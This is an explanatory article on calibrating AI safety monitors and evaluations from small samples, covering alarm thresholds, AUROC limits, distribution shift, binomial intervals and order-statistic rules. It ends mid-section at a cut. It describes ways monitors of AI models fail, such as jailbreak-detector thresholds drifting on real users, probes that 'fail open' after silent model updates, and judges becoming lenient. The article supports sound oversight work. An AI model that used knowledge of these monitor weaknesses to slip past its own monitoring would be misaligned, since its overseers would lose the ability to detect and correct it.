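# Calibrating AI evaluations and monitors on short samples under distribution shift

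## What is fitted, on what data, and what can change afterwards

Companies that deploy AI models use monitors, which score a model's inputs, outputs or internal activations and raise an alarm on some of them. Before release, they also run evaluations, batteries of tests that estimate how often a model succeeds at a task or does harm. Both monitors and evaluations contain numbers fitted to data, such as the score above which an alarm goes off. Calibration means choosing those numbers so that the system's actual rates match its stated ones. The data used for fitting, called the calibration record, often holds only tens or hundreds of cases, and the system then runs for months on inputs that nobody had seen when fitting it.

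### A running case

A team is about to launch a chat assistant with a probe as its monitor. The probe is a small linear classifier that turns the assistant's internal activations on a prompt into a single score. The team has 200 harmless prompts to calibrate the monitor and will tolerate false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. After launch, users will send prompts the team has never seen.

In a similar set-up, *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model past its safety rules) on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. A one per cent false-positive rate on 200 harmless prompts allows only two false alarms, so the threshold depends on the few prompts that happened to score highest.

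### The numbers a team fits

In the running case, the team must set an alarm threshold τ. The monitor raises an alarm on a prompt x when its score s(x) is greater than τ. The threshold determines which conversations the system blocks or sends to a human reviewer, and therefore how many reviewers the team must hire. For example, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 100,000 harmless prompts a day produce 1,000 false alarms. The team needs only harmless prompts to set a threshold for a false-alarm target, using rules given in a later section.

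A score-to-probability map turns a score s into an estimate of P(harmful | s), the chance that a case with that score is harmful. A common choice is the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^−(as+b)), whose two parameters, a and b, are fitted to labelled cases, both harmful and harmless. Teams want probabilities when they have to weigh missed harm against the effort of review. If missing a harmful case is fifty times as bad as reviewing a case, review is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1 in 50. Without the map, a team can't tell which score corresponds to that probability.

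Evaluations often rely on an LLM judge, a language model that labels other models' outputs in place of a human. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it labels harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it labels harmless. A team estimates both by having people label a sample of the same outputs, then uses them to correct the judge's reported rate of harm, which can decide whether a model ships. A judge with a specificity of 95% will report harm in about 5% of outputs from a model that never produces any. Either number means little without the other. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) points out that a drop in false alarms may come from a better judge or from one that now flags fewer outputs of every kind, including harmful ones.

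Some evaluations fit a whole curve. A success curve gives the probability that a model completes a task given the task's difficulty, measured for instance by the hours a skilled person would need. It usually has a midpoint, where the model succeeds half the time, and a slope. Developers use it to judge how much work to give an AI agent without supervision. A tail curve describes how quickly probability falls toward extreme scores or rare failures. A developer who has run a few thousand test queries can use it to estimate what will happen over millions, including failures that never appeared in testing.

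### Ranking and operating point

A threshold produces two kinds of error, so it takes two rates to describe it. Counting true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN), where "positive" means an alarm, *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) writes them as

FPR(τ) = FP / (FP + TN)

TPR(τ) = TP / (TP + FN)

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that do. A monitor's operating point is its FPR and TPR at the threshold in use.

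Lowering τ can only add alarms, so the FPR and TPR each rise or stay the same. As τ moves from above the highest score to below the lowest, the pairs of FPR and TPR trace the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the most common single-number summary of a detector. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one.

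The link between the area and the probability takes one step. Pick a harmless case with score t. The TPR at threshold t is the share of harmful cases that score above it. The area under the curve averages that share over all harmless cases:

AUROC = ∫ TPR(t) f₀(t) dt = P(S₁ > S₀)

Here f₀ is the density of harmless scores, S₁ is the score of a random harmful case, and S₀ is the score of a random harmless one. The result contains no threshold. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives the full proof. On a finite record, the calculation counts pairs, with each tie counted as one half, as in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020).

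Ten invented cases show what this leaves out. Scores have no natural unit, and the threshold is 70 throughout.

| Case | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor B, all scores +15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless 1 | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Harmless 2 | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| Harmless 3 | 20 | 50 | 65 |
| Harmless 4 | 30 | 60 | 75 |
| Harmless 5 | 68 | 65 | 80 |
| Harmful 1 | 40 | 20 | 35 |
| Harmful 2 | 45 | 75 | 90 |
| Harmful 3 | 50 | 80 | 95 |
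| Harmful 4 | 55 | 85 | 100 |
| Harmful 5 | 60 | 90 | 105 |
| **AUROC** | 20/25 = 0.80 | 20/25 = 0.80 | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| **FPR at 70** | 0/5 | 0/5 | 2/5 |
| **TPR at 70** | 0/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |

Monitors A and B each score the harmful case higher in 20 of the 25 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless case, so they have the same AUROC. At a threshold of 70, neither raises a false alarm, but B catches four of the five harmful cases and A catches none. Any threshold that avoids false alarms makes A miss every harmful case, because one harmless case outscores them all. If the team accepted one false alarm among the five harmless cases, A would be the better monitor, because it would catch all five harmful cases at a threshold of 35, while B would still catch only four. The AUROC doesn't show which monitor is better for the team, nor does it indicate which threshold to use, a limit that *Data,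 Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) also notes. For a team with a 1% false-alarm budget, little of the ROC curve matters beyond its far left end.

### Sampling error and the unrepresentative record

Suppose the team picks a threshold and measures its false-alarm rate on a fresh set of n harmless prompts from the same source as the 200. Call the measured rate r̂, the true rate among all prompts from that source r_source, and the rate among real users r_use. The gap between what the team measured and what its users will experience splits in two:

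r̂ − r_use = (r̂ − r_source) + (r_source − r_use)

The left-hand bracket is sampling error, which arises because the n prompts are a limited draw. Its typical size is √(r_source(1 − r_source)/n), so four times as many prompts halve it. The right-hand bracket does not depend on n. If the threshold gives a rate of 1% on curated instructions and 4% on what users type, then testing 20,000 curated prompts will estimate the 1% precisely, but the rate for users will still be 4%. The larger sample even does some harm, because its narrower error bars make the wrong number look more trustworthy.

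Either of the two errors can make the realised rate miss its target. To tell them apart, Tehabsim and colleagues allowed for the deviation that chance alone could produce with 200 calibration prompts. They also calibrated on real-user sets cut to the same size as the curated one, so that the number of prompts could not explain a difference in results.

Ordinary data collection can produce unrepresentative records. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use the term sample selection bias for a systematic flaw in collection or labelling that makes some cases more likely to enter the data than others. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company used university students as controls. A classifier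 could then separate the groups by age, diet or hormone levels without learning anything about the disease. A team runs a similar risk if it fills its harmless set with prompts its own engineers wrote, or with tidy instructions from a public dataset.

### Three kinds of shift in the data

A regime is a set of conditions (users, inputs, model version, policy) under which the data distribution is roughly stable. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution the calibration record was drawn from and the one the system is used on. If the record was badly chosen, there is already a shift at launch.

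Each input x has a label y, harmful or harmless. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define shift as a change in the joint distribution P(x, y), which can be factored as P(y | x)P(x) or as P(x | y)P(y). They classify shifts by which factor changes.

**Covariate shift** changes P(x), the mix of inputs, but leaves P(y | x) unchanged. Suppose 90% of the team's harmless prompts are ordinary chat, on which the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and 10% are programming questions, on which the rate is 5.5%. The overall rate is 1.0%, which is the target. After launch, the assistant becomes popular with software developers, and programming questions make up half of the harmless traffic. The overall rate rises to 3.0%, although each prompt gets the same score and label as before.

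Covariate shift can also make a score-to-probability map inaccurate, even though the relation of input to label has by definition not changed. This is because a score compresses the input, almost always irreversibly. If chat prompts that score 60 are harmful half the time and programming prompts that score 60 almost never are, then P(harmful | s = 60) depends on the mix of chat and programming prompts. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) cites earlier work which found that covariate shift carries over to transformed data only if the transformation is invertible.

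**Label shift**, which older papers call prior probability shift, changes P(y), the share of harmful cases, but not P(x | y), the distribution of inputs within each class. It would happen if an online forum sent the assistant a wave of people with familiar jailbreaks. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves that a fixed classifier's error rates within each class don't change under label shift, because its output depends on the label only through the input, and the inputs within each class have the same distribution as before. So the monitor's FPR and TPR stay the same, as do a judge's sensitivity and specificity.

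The probability that an alarm is genuine depends on how common harmful prompts are, even if the monitor's TPR and FPR stay the same. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, about 7% of alarms are genuine when one prompt in a thousand is harmful, and about 45% when one in a hundred is. A map from scores to probabilities fitted at the lower rate would badly understate the probability that a prompt is harmful at the higher rate.

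**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. For example, the company might rewrite its usage policy so that requests for drug dosages, previously considered harmless, now count as violations. The prompts and the monitor's scores stay the same, but some of the labels the team used for calibration are now wrong. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest kind of shift, because a learning procedure cannot anticipate arbitrary changes in what the labels mean. Pure concept shift also cannot be detected from unlabelled traffic, because the distribution of inputs, P(x), does not change.

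Whether a monitor faces covariate shift or prior probability shift depends partly on what "harmful" means. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the first term for problems where the input determines the label, and the second for problems where the label gives rise to the input, as a disease gives rise to symptoms. The text determines the label if "harmful" means that a prompt breaks a written policy, but if it means that the user intends harm, the intent gives rise to the text. A launch can easily change several things together, and a new mix of inputs will often bring a new share of harmful ones. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that changes in both factors of the joint distribution of inputs and labels were rare, and too hard to solve at the time. It is hard to assume they are rare when the entire user base is new.

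A distribution shift does not necessarily harm performance. If people switch from asking about football to asking about cricket, P(x) changes, but the false-alarm rate may not. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish whether the distribution has changed at all from whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance the user set beforehand.

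### When the monitored model is replaced

All three definitions assume that a given input has a fixed score. This assumption fails for a probe, because its score depends on the activations of the underlying model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies the case where the model is updated but the probe and its threshold are not. The same prompt then gets a different score, even if P(x, y) has not changed.

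The last column of the table shows the simplest example, in which every score has gone up by 15. The order of the cases is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.80, but two harmless cases have crossed the threshold and the FPR has gone from zero to 40%. Shire and Kim say that a guardrail "fails closed" when an update at least doubles the share of harmless prompts it flags, and "fails open" when an update cuts that share by at least half.

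Providers change their models without renaming them, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) observes, so the team may not learn that an update took place. This matters just as much for an LLM judge that the team rents from a provider, because the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity apply to the version the team tested. Changes in the assistant don't affect a separate text classifier that sees only users' prompts, but if the classifier scores the assistant's replies, a new assistant changes its mix of inputs.

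### Exchangeability

Statistical guarantees for fitted numbers need some assumption that ties the record to the cases that come later, and the usual one is exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ exchangeable if, for every reordering σ of the indices,

(Z₁, …, Zₙ) has the same distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)).

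Informally, the cases were equally likely to appear in any order. This holds for independent draws from one distribution and for draws without replacement from a finite pool. The cases don't have to be independent. For example, two yes-or-no cases might disagree three times out of four, with "yes, no" as likely as "no, yes" and "yes, yes" as likely as "no, no". Each case depends on the other, but swapping them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

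In the running case, if the next user's harmless prompt is exchangeable with the 200 in the record, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking. Ignoring ties, the chance that it is higher than all 200 is then exactly 1 in 201, whatever the distribution of scores.

Whether the team can assume that new harmless prompts are exchangeable with the recorded ones depends on what changes at launch. Under pure label shift, where only the proportion of harmful prompts changes, the harmless prompts can remain exchangeable with the record even though the traffic as a whole is not. That is enough for a false-alarm target, which concerns only harmless prompts. If the mix of harmless prompts changes, they are generally no longer exchangeable with the record. If the model changes, the 200 stored scores are no longer exchangeable with new scores, but the 200 prompts are still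 usable, and the team can run them through the new model and score them again.

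## How precisely a short record fixes a rate

Suppose for now that nothing shifts at launch, so the only error is sampling error. The team has set its threshold and tests it on a fresh set of 200 harmless prompts from the same source as the first set. Two trigger an alarm, so the measured false-positive rate is 1%. The true rate could be much higher or lower. The same uncertainty applies to any rate estimated by counting, such as a pass rate on an evaluation or a judge's sensitivity.

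The usual model treats the cases as independent, each with the same probability p of failing, where "failure" stands for whatever event the team counts. The number of failures K in n cases then follows the binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k cases fail. The typical sampling error given earlier, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the standard error of the estimate p̂ = k/n. Since p is unknown, the textbook interval, also called the Wald interval, puts p̂ in its place:

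p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of many independent cases is roughly normally distributed. A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. Its coverage is the share of samples in which it actually does.

With 0 failures in 30 tests, p̂ and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. Taken literally, that interval would mean that thirty clean tests prove the system never fails. With 2 alarms in 200, the interval runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, which includes negative rates that are impossible.

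A larger sample can reduce the coverage of the standard 95% interval. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) computed its coverage for a true rate of 0.5% and found 94.5% at n = 591 but 79.2% at n = 592. When a sample contains exactly one failure, the interval's upper end is about 2.96/n, which is just above 0.5% at n = 591 and just below it at n = 592. About 15% of samples contain exactly one failure, and the intervals from all of them miss the true rate at the larger size. Textbooks often allow the interval when np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, but Brown and colleagues prove that coverage can then still be as low as 87.5%, however large n is. The rule also requires knowing p, the rate being estimated.

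For a moderate rate and a few hundred cases, the choice of interval hardly matters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with a rate of 88% on 300 cases. The textbook interval is 84.3% to 91.7%, and the Wilson interval, described next, is 83.8% to 91.2%. Safety work mostly concerns rates near 0 or 1, where the intervals differ widely.

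### Three intervals for small samples

**Wilson.** The Wilson interval keeps the unknown p in the standard error. It collects every p for which |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, whose two roots are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With no failures, the upper end of the interval simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which is 11.4% for n = 30. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how language models' protective interventions vary with deployment, has many cells in which 0 of 30 responses showed a given behaviour. It reports an interval of 0 to 11.4% for these cells, and rejects the normal approximation because that would give them an interval of zero width.

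**Clopper–Pearson.** This interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper end is the p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower end is the p at which k or more would. In practice, software reads both from the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

lower = 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

upper = 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

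The lower end is 0 when k = 0, and the upper end is 1 when k = n. Clopper–Pearson is an "exact" method, which *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) defines as one whose coverage is at least the stated level for every p. Guaranteeing this coverage makes the interval wider.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the team believes about the failure rate p before testing. If the prior is Beta(a, b), then k failures in n cases update it to Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and the middle 95% of that distribution is a 95% credible interval. The Jeffreys interval uses a = b = ½. A uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, has a = b = 1. Given the prior and the data, p has a 95% probability of lying in the credible interval, whereas a 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain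 p in about 95% of repeated samples.

| Method | 0 of 30 | 2 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook (Wald) | 0 to 0 | −0.4% to 2.4% |
| Wilson | 0 to 11.4% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 11.6% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 8.0% | 0.2% to 3.2% |
| Uniform prior | 0.1% to 11.2% | 0.3% to 3.5% |

In the running case, the team measured a false-alarm rate of 1%, which matched its target. Every usable method puts the upper end of the interval above 3%, so the data are compatible with a true rate more than three times the target.

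### When nothing fails

A clean record deserves its own formula, because it is what teams most like to report. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean record at least a 5% chance satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the 95% upper bound is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean cases | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
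| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Since −ln 0.05 is about 3, the bound is close to 3/n. It is lower than the Clopper–Pearson figure for 0 of 30 because it puts the whole 5% error allowance on one side. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) and says that bounding the rate at 1% takes 299 clean prompts. One failure would raise the requirement to 473 prompts.

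The bound also assumes that the team fixes the test in advance and reports the result whatever it is. A system that fails on 5.8% of prompts has a 5% chance of getting through 50 prompts without a failure. If the team tests five such systems and reports only those that pass, it has a 23% chance of having at least one to report.

Ruling out a high failure rate is easier than showing that a rate has improved. Kaur compares two hypotheses, a failure rate of p and a rate half as large, and asks how much a record with no failures should shift the odds between them. For 1% against 0.5%, 138 prompts without a failure halve the odds of the higher rate, and 458 reduce them to a tenth. For 0.1% against 0.05%, 520 prompts without a failure, the size of the AdvBench benchmark of harmful requests, multiply the odds by only 0.77. Failures too rare to appear in any test of practical size require the tail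 curves described in a later section.

### How often the intervals are right

Two simulation studies have tested these methods at the sample sizes that AI evaluations use. Because the true rate is known in a simulation, researchers can measure a method's coverage by counting how often its intervals contain that rate.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Textbook intervals contained the true rate less often than stated at every size. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and takes the spread of the results, also had coverage that was too low. It can't help with a clean record, because resampling all zeros yields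 only zeros. The Wilson interval and the uniform-prior Bayesian interval stayed close to their stated coverage, and the Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

This design favours the Bayesian method. When the true rates come from the same distribution as the prior, credible intervals have the right average coverage by construction. The true rates are also spread evenly from 0 to 1, so few are close to either end, where the textbook interval does worst.

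Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more extreme rates while building evalstats, a software package for analysing small evaluations. The simulations used twelve fixed pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 datasets for each combination of rate and sample size. Arawjo also drew small subsets from the results of large real benchmarks and treated the score on the full benchmark as the truth. All intervals have a nominal level of 95%.

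| Method | Average coverage | Worst combination | Coverage at n = 15 | Average width (points) | Coverage on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook (Wald) | 82.6% | 16.6% | 69.1% | 18.2 | 90.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 69.4% | 18.3 | 91.0% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 20.9 | 95.8% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 96.3% | 20.2 | 95.6% |
| Uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 20.9 | 95.9% |
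| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 23.0 | 97.5% |

The textbook interval did worst with a true failure rate of 2% and ten cases, because 82% of such samples contain no failures, and each of those gives a zero-width interval at 0%, which misses the true rate. At 100 cases, the textbook interval's coverage was still only 91.3%.

Arawjo recommends Wilson over Jeffreys mainly to keep the package's methods frequentist, and Brown and colleagues had called the choice between them a matter of taste for samples of 40 or fewer. Average coverage supports that view, but the two intervals differ when the record contains no failures. For 0 failures in 30, the upper end is 8.0% with Jeffreys and 11.4% with Wilson. When the claim is that a failure rate lies below some limit, and a mistake would be serious, Clopper–Pearson's guaranteed coverage is worth the extra two or three points of width.

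The studies disagree more over comparing two systems on the same questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that every non-Bayesian method they tried for this had too little coverage on small samples. Arawjo tested one they had not tried, the Bonett–Price interval, which adjusts the textbook formula for paired data. Its lowest coverage in the synthetic tests was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian paired method, and its intervals were slightly narrower on average.

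### Prompts that resemble one another

All these intervals are calculated as if the cases were independent. Cases in a test set often aren't. For example, a team short of prompts may write 20 templates and fill each with ten different names or topics. If the monitor misclassifies one prompt from a template, it will probably misclassify others from the same template.

The intraclass correlation ρ measures this resemblance. It is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same template. In a group of m prompts, the variance of the number of failures is

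m p(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρ p(1 − p) = m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first term is the binomial variance, and the second adds the covariance of every ordered pair. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would give the same precision. For 200 prompts from 20 templates with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the effective sample size is about 36. Using this effective size in the Wilson formula widens the interval around a measured 1% from 0.3–3.6% to 0.1–11.3%.

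Measured correlations vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026) ran four models five times on each of 120 prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of maintenance questions drawn from a set of rules, with about 45 questions per rule, found correlations around 0.9. These reduced its effective sample size to about 130 and widened the margin of error on a score of 75% from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points, too wide to separate the three leading models. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that clustering barely changed the standard errors in data from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, because users there rarely repeat a prompt.

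Running the same prompt more often is a poor substitute for writing new ones. N repeats with correlation ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that approaches 1/ρ as N grows but never exceeds it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times and found that, on one benchmark, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Such repeats can show how much a judge's ratings vary, but they add little to a human check of whether the ratings are right. A later section covers that check.

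When a record contains enough failures, a team can estimate the effect of clustering without choosing ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) proposes clustered standard errors, which add the products of deviations for all pairs within a cluster to the ordinary variance. Another method is to resample whole clusters. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests models on strategic games, the resulting intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals, which assume independence. But Bowyer and colleagues found that, on small samples, intervals based on clustered standard errors also contained the true value less often than stated. In their tests, only intervals from a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster reached their stated coverage, and the data were again simulated from the same kind of model.

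Neither correction works on a clean record. Every deviation is zero, so the clustered standard error is also zero, and the data give almost no information about ρ. The team has to take a value from similar tests or assume the worst case, in which the 20 templates count as only 20 cases. The upper bound after 200 clean prompts is then 13.9%, compared with 1.5% under independence.

### What a prior adds, and what it hides

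When data are few, the result can depend heavily on the prior. After 50 clean prompts, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 5.7% with a uniform prior and 3.8% with the Jeffreys prior. If the previous version of a team's monitor had a failure rate of about 1%, the team might instead use Beta(1, 99), a prior with a mean of 1%. The limit would then be 2.0%.

The extra confidence comes from the team's prior, which counts as 99 clean prompts that the team never ran on the new monitor. Under a Beta(1, b) prior, n clean cases give an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+b)), which is the zero-failure bound for n + b cases.

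Supporters of informative priors would reply that earlier evidence should count. If thousands of tests had put the old monitor's rate near 1%, it would be odd to treat 90% as equally plausible for its successor. Bowyer and colleagues accept that informative priors can tighten error bars, but they use uniform ones so that the result depends only on the benchmark. They also tested cases where the true rates don't match the uniform prior, such as when they cluster around 83% or 17%. The intervals became too wide, but the problem faded as data accumulated. This is reassuring about vague priors, but the tests did not include a confident prior that was wrong, which is the greater danger in a safety case. For instance, if 2 of the 50 prompts fail, the upper end of the interval is 4.8% with the team's prior and 13.5% with the uniform prior.

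A uniform prior is not neutral either, because it puts a 99% probability on the failure rate being above 1% before any testing. This prior usually errs on the side of caution, but it can push the whole interval too high. With a true rate of 2% and ten cases, a single failure gives a credible interval from 2.3% to 41%, which excludes the true rate, and at least one failure occurs in 18% of such samples. Clopper–Pearson doesn't avoid this problem entirely, though it does err in a known direction. Its upper end equals the Bayesian one for Beta(1, 0), a prior concentrated near a failure rate of 100%.

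It is sensible to publish the counts and the Clopper–Pearson limit alongside any Bayesian result, so that readers can see how much the prior contributed. If the launch decision depends on the prior, the 50 prompts don't provide enough evidence to make it on their own. Using an informative prior from an earlier model or user base also means assuming that the old failure rate still applies, and after an update the team may need to test that assumption.

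## Setting an alarm threshold from a small harmless sample

The team in the running case can set a threshold for its 1% false-alarm budget using its 200 harmless prompts, without any harmful ones. This helps because a collection of known attacks goes out of date as new jailbreaks and new kinds of harm appear, a problem that Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) raise in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. But the threshold depends on the few highest harmless scores, which vary a lot from one small sample to the next.

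### Why the 99th percentile overshoots

The obvious method is to set the threshold at the third-highest of the 200 scores. The alarm goes off only on scores greater than the threshold, so two prompts, or 1%, would set it off.

Let c be the score that exactly 1% of all harmless prompts from this source exceed. The team would like to put its threshold at c, but it doesn't know where c is. On average, two of its 200 prompts score above c. If two or fewer do, the third-highest score is below c, and the monitor's true FPR is above 1%. The number of prompts above c follows the binomial distribution, so

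P(FPR > 1%) = P(at most 2 of 200 prompts score above c) = 68%

Using the second-highest score instead lowers this probability to 40%. As the record grows, both probabilities approach 50%, because a large sample's percentile is about as likely to fall below the true percentile as above it.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed the problem by simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, with about half the cases in the class where errors had to stay rare, and used each dataset to set a threshold for a 5% error rate in that class. About half of the thresholds had a true error rate above 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error rate over five parts of the data, did no better. Its estimate of the error rate at each threshold is unbiased, but the team picks the threshold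 whose estimate just meets the target, and that estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

### The order-statistic rule

To be confident of staying within the budget, the team has to set the threshold higher than the sample percentile. Tong and colleagues give a rule for how much higher, which they call the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm. The name refers to a classical approach to testing that first limits one kind of error and then makes the other as rare as possible. The rule works with any monitor that produces a score, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The team chooses the largest acceptable FPR, α, and the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ, often 5%. It then takes four steps:

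1. Score n harmless cases that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, and call the r-th highest T_r.
3. For each rank r, calculate the probability that a threshold at T_r has a true FPR above α.
4. Take the largest r for which this probability is at most δ, and raise an alarm on scores greater than T_r.

The largest acceptable r gives the lowest acceptable threshold, which catches the most harmful cases.

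The third step uses the same argument as before. A threshold at T_r has an FPR above α exactly when fewer than r of the n scores exceed the true cut-off c. Each score exceeds c with probability α, so

P(FPR > α) = Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, r − 1

Equivalently, the true FPR of a threshold at T_r follows a Beta(r, n − r + 1) distribution, whose mean is r/(n + 1).

With 1,000 harmless prompts and a 1% target, the probability that the true FPR exceeds the target is 1.0% for a threshold at the fourth-highest score, 2.9% at the fifth and 6.6% at the sixth. With δ = 5%, the rule therefore sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score. Four of the 1,000 prompts score above it, so the measured rate is 0.4%. The true FPR averages about 0.5%, half the target, because the rule requires 95% confidence that it won't exceed 1%.

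With fewer prompts, the team has to move toward the top of the list, and the highest score is as far as it can go. A threshold there has an FPR above α with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, the chance that no prompt in the record scores above c. Setting (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives the smallest usable sample:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For 95% confidence, this is 59 cases for a 5% target and 299 for a 1% target. The next table also gives the number of cases needed before the rule allows a lower threshold.

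| Threshold at | 10% target | 5% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| Second highest | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| Third highest | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| Fourth highest | 76 | 153 | 773 |
| Fifth highest | 89 | 181 | 913 |

The first two entries in the 1% column, 299 and 473, also appear in the previous section's bounds, because a threshold at the highest score produces no alarms on the record and a threshold at the second-highest produces one.

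The team's 200 prompts are too few for a 1% target. Even a threshold at the highest of the 200 scores has a 13% chance of an FPR above 1%. The team could accept a limit of 1.5%, which 200 prompts support at 95% confidence, or accept 87% confidence in the 1% limit. It could also collect 99 more prompts. If it has another 200 set aside for testing, it could add those and use the highest of the 400 scores, but it would then have no fresh prompts to check the result.

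Another way to avoid the minimum sample size is to assume a shape for the distribution. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) discusses a lung-cancer dataset with only 31 cases of the rarer type, where a 5% limit on errors in that class would need 59. The paper models the data as normally distributed and calculates the threshold from the fitted distribution, which removes the minimum. This is risky for a monitor because the threshold then depends on the normal curve being accurate among the highest 1% of scores, and a sample of 31 can't show whether it is.

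### Independence and ties

The calculation assumes that the harmless scores are independent draws from one distribution and that future harmless cases come from the same distribution. Prompts written from a shared template are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of prompts. In the worst case, 300 prompts from 20 templates count as only 20 independent cases, which is too few even for a 10% target.

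Ties matter when the monitor is an LLM judge that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 harmless prompts receive a 9 and three receive a 10, so the fifth-highest score is 9. An alarm on scores greater than 9 would flag three prompts, while an alarm on scores of 9 or more would flag 33, or 3.3%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) proves that the guarantee holds for tied scores if the alarm requires a score strictly greater than the threshold. Ties then make the true FPR lower than the calculated rate. Gao's code originally used "greater than or equal to", but correcting this did not change the study's results because no test score equaled a threshold.

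### Control on average

A weaker guarantee needs fewer cases. Conformal risk control limits the FPR on average over all the calibration sets that the team might have drawn. If A of the n harmless cases score above the threshold, the method chooses the lowest threshold for which

(A + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

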